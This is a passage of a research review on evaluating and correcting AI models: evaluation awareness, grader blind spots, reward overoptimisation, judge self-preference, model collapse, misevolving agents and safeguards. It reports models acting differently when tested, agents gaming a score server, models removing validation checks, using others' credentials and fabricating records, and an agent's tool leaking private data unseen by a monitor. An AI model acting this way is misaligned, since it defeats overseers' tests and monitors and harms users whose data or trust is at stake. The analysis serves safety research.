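When the detector is used once, a model that passes has an 83% chance of being improved, up from 50%. Rejecting a model and retraining with the same recipe doesn't by itself weaken this evidence. If each attempt is an independent draw from the same mixture of models, the first to pass still has an 83% chance. But if the developer uses each rejection to choose the next recipe, the detector starts to influence the model, as a reused held-out test does. The developer has only a few pass/fail results to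 select on, whereas training against the detector can use its output on thousands of examples.

In the last row, a pass is almost no evidence that a model has improved, because nearly all conditional models pass too. The training might still be worthwhile if it turns many conditional models into improved ones. It would have to raise the share of improved models from 50% to about 81% for a passing model to be as likely to be improved as in the first row. To confirm that increase, the developer would need a different detector that wasn't used in training.

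A separate detector also needs validation. OpenAI is checking candidate detectors against the test awareness that current models still express in their reasoning. This works only while models continue to express it, and a detector that finds stated awareness may miss unstated awareness. Hobbhahn worries that every remedy could make awareness less visible without reducing its influence.

### Realistic tests and tests from deployment

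Making a test more realistic removes some of the signs a model can use to recognise it. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company still thinks models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and it intends to keep other arguments for safety alongside these tests.

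Realism also depends on what the model believes. Hobbhahn described a scenario about a successor to o4-mini that failed because the model did not believe that o4 existed. His team had to rewrite it to fit the model's mistaken beliefs. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a plausible task mattered more than a realistic scenario. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness even in capable models, so a developer should try simple changes like this before building an elaborate environment.

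Another remedy is to limit what models learn about evaluations during training. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists this alongside realistic environments and suppressing awareness. But in the anti-scheming study, awareness rose despite data filtering, and in o3 it rose without any alignment environments. Filtering may slow the rise, but a developer can't assume that filtering will prevent it.

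Tests based on deployment start from situations that users have created. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses this approach to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. Unlike with traditional evaluations, the models took the simulations for tests about as often as they took real use for a test. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11 cases.

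A model can recognise even these simulations as tests. OpenAI warns that it may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool outputs, even when the conversation itself is real. A model may also believe a test is real but behave differently once deployed, because the test didn't reproduce the conditions of the actual job. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives a cybersecurity test as an example. Past conversations also can't cover uses that begin only once a more capable model is available.

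Sampling ordinary use is also an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a developer tests 3,000 independent conversations and finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 1,000 failures. OpenAI therefore also uses auditing agents with large computing budgets to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Such audits can find failures that random samples miss, but they don't estimate how common those failures are.

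Tests drawn from deployment lose much of their advantage if the developer trains on them, and so do evaluations built from incidents, like those OpenAI made after its long-running model misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that developers who repeatedly optimise against evaluations built from misbehaviour they caught may favour models that misbehave only where they aren't monitored. The developer can use some incidents for the correction and keep others for the final test, but neither set will contain the failures that monitoring missed.

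## When AI systems diagnose and grade their own corrections

A single language model can now carry out a whole round by finding the failures, writing the training data and grading the retrained model. This makes rounds cheap to run, but the developer no longer has a second person or system to catch what the first missed. Suppose a model's answers wrongly describe a certain medicine as safe to take with alcohol. When the model looks for failures, it will pass over answers that repeat the error. It may also write the error into the training data, and it will mark the retrained model's answers as correct when they contain the error. A closely related model may do the same, because developers often train related models on similar data.

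### Failures the grader can't see

Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 outputs are bad, and the grader catches 150 of them and misses 50. If a correction turns all 150 into good outputs, the grader reports a failure rate of 0% while 5% of outputs are still bad. If the developer discards the 150 instead, the 50 missed failures make up 5.9% of the remaining 850 outputs.

The loop then has no diagnosed failures left to correct. A correction that generalises could still reduce the hidden failures, but the grader would report 0% either way.

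Further rounds can also make things worse if the developer selects outputs by the grader's approval. Suppose 95% of outputs are now good and 5% are hidden failures. The grader approves every hidden failure but only 80% of the good outputs, perhaps because it scores confident answers above those that express uncertainty. In each round, the developer trains the model on the approved outputs, and the model learns to produce good outputs and hidden failures in the same proportions. After one round, the share of hidden failures is 5 / (5 + 95 × 0.8), or 6.2%. Each further round multiplies the ratio of hidden failures to good outputs by 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

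| Rounds of selection | Outputs the grader rejects | Outputs that are really bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 32.9% |

The grader's results would show steady progress while the true failure rate rose more than sixfold. If the grader approved good outputs and hidden failures equally often, the true rate would stay at 5%. Selection raises the failure rate here because the grader favours confidence, which is more common in hidden failures than in good outputs.

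### When the grader drifts from human judgement

A well-studied form of this problem is reward-model overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, as a language model trains against a fixed reward model, the reward model's scores almost always rise. Human approval also rises at first, but then often falls.

One remedy is to retrain the reward model in every round on fresh judgements of the latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion weights, which let them measure the true score throughout. Each round had four steps.

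1. The language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one.
2. A much smaller reward model, usually with 70 million weights, learned from these choices. If it scores two answers *R*₀ and *R*₁, it gives the first a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(*R*₁ − *R*₀)) of being the better one. A lead of two points means 88%.
3. The language model trained for 6,000 steps to raise the small model's score.
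4. Both reward models scored its answers to 2,000 instructions that it hadn't trained on.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had drifted far from its starting point (a KL divergence above about 200). The penalty for drift was very weak, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. In later rounds, the small reward model matched the gold one more closely, and in the best versions of the loop the gold score stayed positive even after large drift. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

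Wolf and colleagues also compared several ways to run the loop. Training the reward model on the preference data from all rounds worked best, partly because this gave it more data each time. Using only the newest data, or a fixed-size sample from every round, worked less well. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although combining them became more competitive when the models had 160 million weights.

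Results depended heavily on which language model each round started from, and restarting from the original was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest model, it overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, with an average gold score that did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

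These results support repeated rounds, but only with a reliable judge outside the loop. The gold model supplied new judgements each round, and these were correct by definition. If the small reward model had labelled its own training data, it could not have learned about its mistakes. The experiment also used a language model with only 410 million weights, and the gold model's preferences may differ from people's.

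### Graders that favour their own answers

A judge model may also give its own answers better scores than they deserve, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. To avoid this problem, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses questions that the judge answered wrongly. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one 40% of the time, and prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model 35% of the time. Only the difference of 5 points counts as self-preference, because the other 35 points reflect how hard the questions are for the judge.

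Recent measurements that control for quality disagree. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Removing the grading rubric did not weaken the effect. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding names would have offered little protection.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether judges favour their own answers because the text is more predictable to them. It measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the most predictable answers, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. Predictability therefore can't explain the programming result, though it may explain much of the health one. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge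 recognised as its own.

By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know who had produced an answer. The judges scored selections instead of written text, so they had no writing style to recognise. Among selections of equal quality, they gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. The medical and programming judges may have recognised their own style without a label, which would explain why the studies disagree.

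Using a different model from the same family may not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work in which judges favoured models from their own family and models that behave like them. In a loop where a model from the judge's family writes the training answers, the retrained model may score higher because it has learned to sound like the judge. To check for this, a developer could have the model that wrote the training answers rewrite the original model's answers without changing their content, then have the judge grade them again. If the scores rise almost as much as they did after the correction, most of the improvement is probably in style.

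### Training on the model's own outputs

Repeatedly training a model on its own answers carries a further risk, even if the grader is fair. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models deteriorate when each generation learns only from text generated by the previous one, an effect they called model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

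Random sampling alone can start the process. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are of a valuable kind, such as refusals of unusual harmful requests. If the next version learns only from 100 of the model's outputs, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them is of this kind. With 1,000 outputs, the chance in one round falls to about 0.004%, but the share of such outputs can still drift downwards over many rounds.

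Keeping the original data limits the damage. Shumailov and colleagues found much less deterioration when they kept a tenth of the original data in each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse results from replacing old data with new. In their mathematical model, the error grows with every generation if each one replaces the data, but stays below a fixed limit if new data accumulates alongside the original.

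Most correction loops are far from the worst case, because they start from a model that has already learned from human text and change it only slightly. Replay, which mixes original data into the retraining, offers similar protection. But the original data can preserve only what it contains, and it doesn't remove errors that the grader misses in the new data.

### Agents that change through experience

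Some AI agents keep changing after release without a developer starting each round. They train on tasks they set themselves, save notes about what worked, write tools for later use or rearrange their own steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls these changes "misevolution" when they lead to unintended harm. The table shows three examples, the first with figures from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

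| What the agent changed | Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights, by practising computer tasks | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Its memory, by programming | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Its workflow, by programming | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The memory result came after only three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, with no change to the model's weights. The agent then fulfilled 20.6% of the harmful requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor fulfilled another quarter.

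The workflow result resembles the calculation about selection, because the improved workflow wrote three answers and then combined them in a step that favoured the most detailed one. Detail usually helps in programming, but when the request was for malicious software, this step favoured working attack code over a harmless simulation.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent that remembered which actions had earned good ratings. It behaved safely until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund and learned that refunds please customers. The rating accurately measured the customer's satisfaction but didn't account for the company's interests.

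Models that trained on coding tasks they had written themselves also became less safe, although the data contained nothing openly harmful. One model's safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. These results only compare earlier and later versions of the models, so they can't show that self-written tasks do more damage than tasks written by people. Ordinary training on code and summaries also weakened refusals in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments.

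The fixes Shao and colleagues tried only partly worked. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used a better comparison, running each personal-assistant agent alongside a copy that couldn't change itself. The agents first did everyday tasks, during which they could revise their instructions, memory or tools, and then faced tests of privacy, authorisation and similar limits. In the final test set, the changing agents failed 43.9% of 720 tests and the unchanged copies failed none. But the researchers had searched for cases where only the changing agent failed, so these figures show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

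A more informative count includes every test version tried during the search. The changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24%). Even this difference may be too large, because the search rewrote tests to bring out failures in the changing agents. But the changes also raised task completion in the final set from 35.7% to 47.2%.

The study's grading is also a problem because one of the three models tested, Kimi K2.5, judged every result and revised the test prompts. Kimi failed more often than the other two, so there is no obvious sign that its grading favoured its own results. But the prompts it revised may have been especially good at triggering its own weaknesses.

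Other studies suggest how harm carries over from one task to the next. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) shows that an agent can save an unsafe but successful method as a skill and reuse it. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks before facing harmful requests. According to the survey, this experience made later attacks more successful. Whether a loop can stay safe over many cycles without human input remains an open question, according to the same survey.

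### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher

A grader's blind spots would matter less if a strong model could learn the right behaviour from a supervisor that is often wrong. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train strong models like this. The copies could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. Their main task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, using labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

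The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Over another five days, the agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached a best PGR of 0.97.

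Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on a maths task and 0.47 on a programming task. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the programming results worse. The researchers adjusted the methods' settings for each new task but left the methods themselves unchanged.

The agents had no access to the correct labels, and a separate server calculated the score. They still found ways to game it.

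- On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher.
- On the programming task, an agent ran the code against tests to find out whether it worked.
- Agents changed their prediction for a single test item and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new label was correct.
- Agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

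Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score. In the later search by Chen and colleagues, the monitor flagged 39 proposed corrections for cheating. An independent grader therefore isn't enough if the system being graded can learn how the grader works.

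Out-of-distribution tests didn't expose every trick either. Some methods that exploited patterns in the training data also did well on maths problems from another source and on harder programming problems from the same source, probably because those problems contained the same patterns.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, while the best had reached 0.97. So the trial doesn't show whether the best method would have worked.

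Wen and colleagues tried a method that corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own initial preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely, by only asking the model to choose between A and B. This was a single trial, but it shows that a method can depend on features of the small models and datasets the agents used to develop it.

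### Shared criteria and separate checks in DiagLoop

Another approach lets models run most of the loop but prevents any of them from approving its own work. In *DiagLoop*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find faults in building equipment and to diagnose diseases. They used engineering standards and medical guidelines to write a specification of the known links between causes and symptoms.

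1. A larger model, the teacher, receives a cause and invents a case with matching symptoms and a chain of reasoning.
2. A separate checker compares the case with the specification. A language model translates free text into the specification's categories, and a lookup decides most of the rest.
3. The student sees only the symptoms. It lists the relevant evidence, builds a causal chain and names a cause.
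4. The checker finds the earliest stage that failed. Later training and new cases concentrate on that kind of failure.

Suppose a cooling valve is stuck closed. If the student's conclusion doesn't rule out a dirty cooling coil, the checker rejects it, because dirt can't explain why the valve still reads as closed after a command to open.

After six rounds, the student's whole line of reasoning was correct in 92.0% of equipment cases and 70.2% of medical ones. A student trained once on cases that had passed the checker scored 80.4% and 64.8%. The test used reference answers from outside the loop and replaced the training checker with a separate scorer that the researchers had checked against human experts.

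Experts also audited 1,500 scenarios and found that the checker wrongly accepted 4.25% in the equipment data and 5.11% in the medical data. These errors did not grow from round to round, which is good evidence against the kind of runaway selection in the earlier table, at least over six rounds. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the checker with an unrelated model, the student's score fell by only about one point, so the results don't seem to depend on quirks that the original checker shares with the teacher.

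Even separate checks can miss a gap in the specification, because every stage uses that specification. If a medical guideline omits an unusual symptom, the teacher is unlikely to include it, the checker won't require it and the student earns no reward for considering it. Only the outside test might reveal the omission. On 100 real medical case reports, experts judged the student's reasoning correct in 64% of cases, compared with 57% after the simpler training. That suggests the benefit extends beyond invented cases, but the sample is too small to be sure.

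DiagLoop also depends on rules that somebody can write down and look up. Developers have no comparable rules for flattery or deception, so a checker for those behaviours would have to rely much more on a model's judgement.

### Safeguards

Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the first calculation, 5% of outputs were failures that the grader missed. The table shows how much of that 5% would still go undetected if a second grader also misses a quarter of all failures.

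| Second grader | Of the failures the first missed, share it also misses | Bad outputs left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 25% | 1.25% |
| Close relative | 80% (invented) | 4% |
| Same model, same mistakes | 100% | 5% |

A developer can measure this overlap by giving both graders a set of failures that people have labelled. Graders that work in different ways are more likely to miss different failures. Das and colleagues' monitor, which looked for signs of danger in Kimi's written reasoning, caught 90.0% of harmful outputs caused by changed instructions but only 54.8% of those caused by changed tools. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only on request, so the agent's reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked them. Running the tool on test data would reveal the leak.

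People should also audit a random sample of the outputs that the graders approved. Checking only rejected outputs can show that a grader is too strict, but it can't find bad outputs that the grader missed. If 5% of approved outputs are bad, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The developer needs a sample of around 400 to estimate the rate to within about 2 percentage points. Some of the sample should come from ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

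The developer should keep the original training data, the human judgements from every round and a sample of each version's answers. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists safety evaluation under a changing judge among the field's open problems. If the grader changes between rounds, a better score may mean only that the new grader is more lenient. Having the new grader rescore the stored answers shows whether the model improved or the grader became more lenient, and comparing its scores with the human judgements shows whether it has become more or less accurate.

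Rollback requires a saved copy of everything that can change, which for an agent includes its memory, tools and workflow as well as its weights. Restoring the weights of the customer-service agent would not have helped, because only its memory had changed. Frequent audits show which copy to restore. If that agent was safe at round 50 and unsafe at round 60, the developer can restore the copy from round 50 and look for the cause in rounds 51 to 60.

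*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a correct final program doesn't prove that the earlier versions ran safely. Developers therefore need to limit what each version can do while the agent is still changing, since a rollback can't recover refunds already paid or private data already sent.
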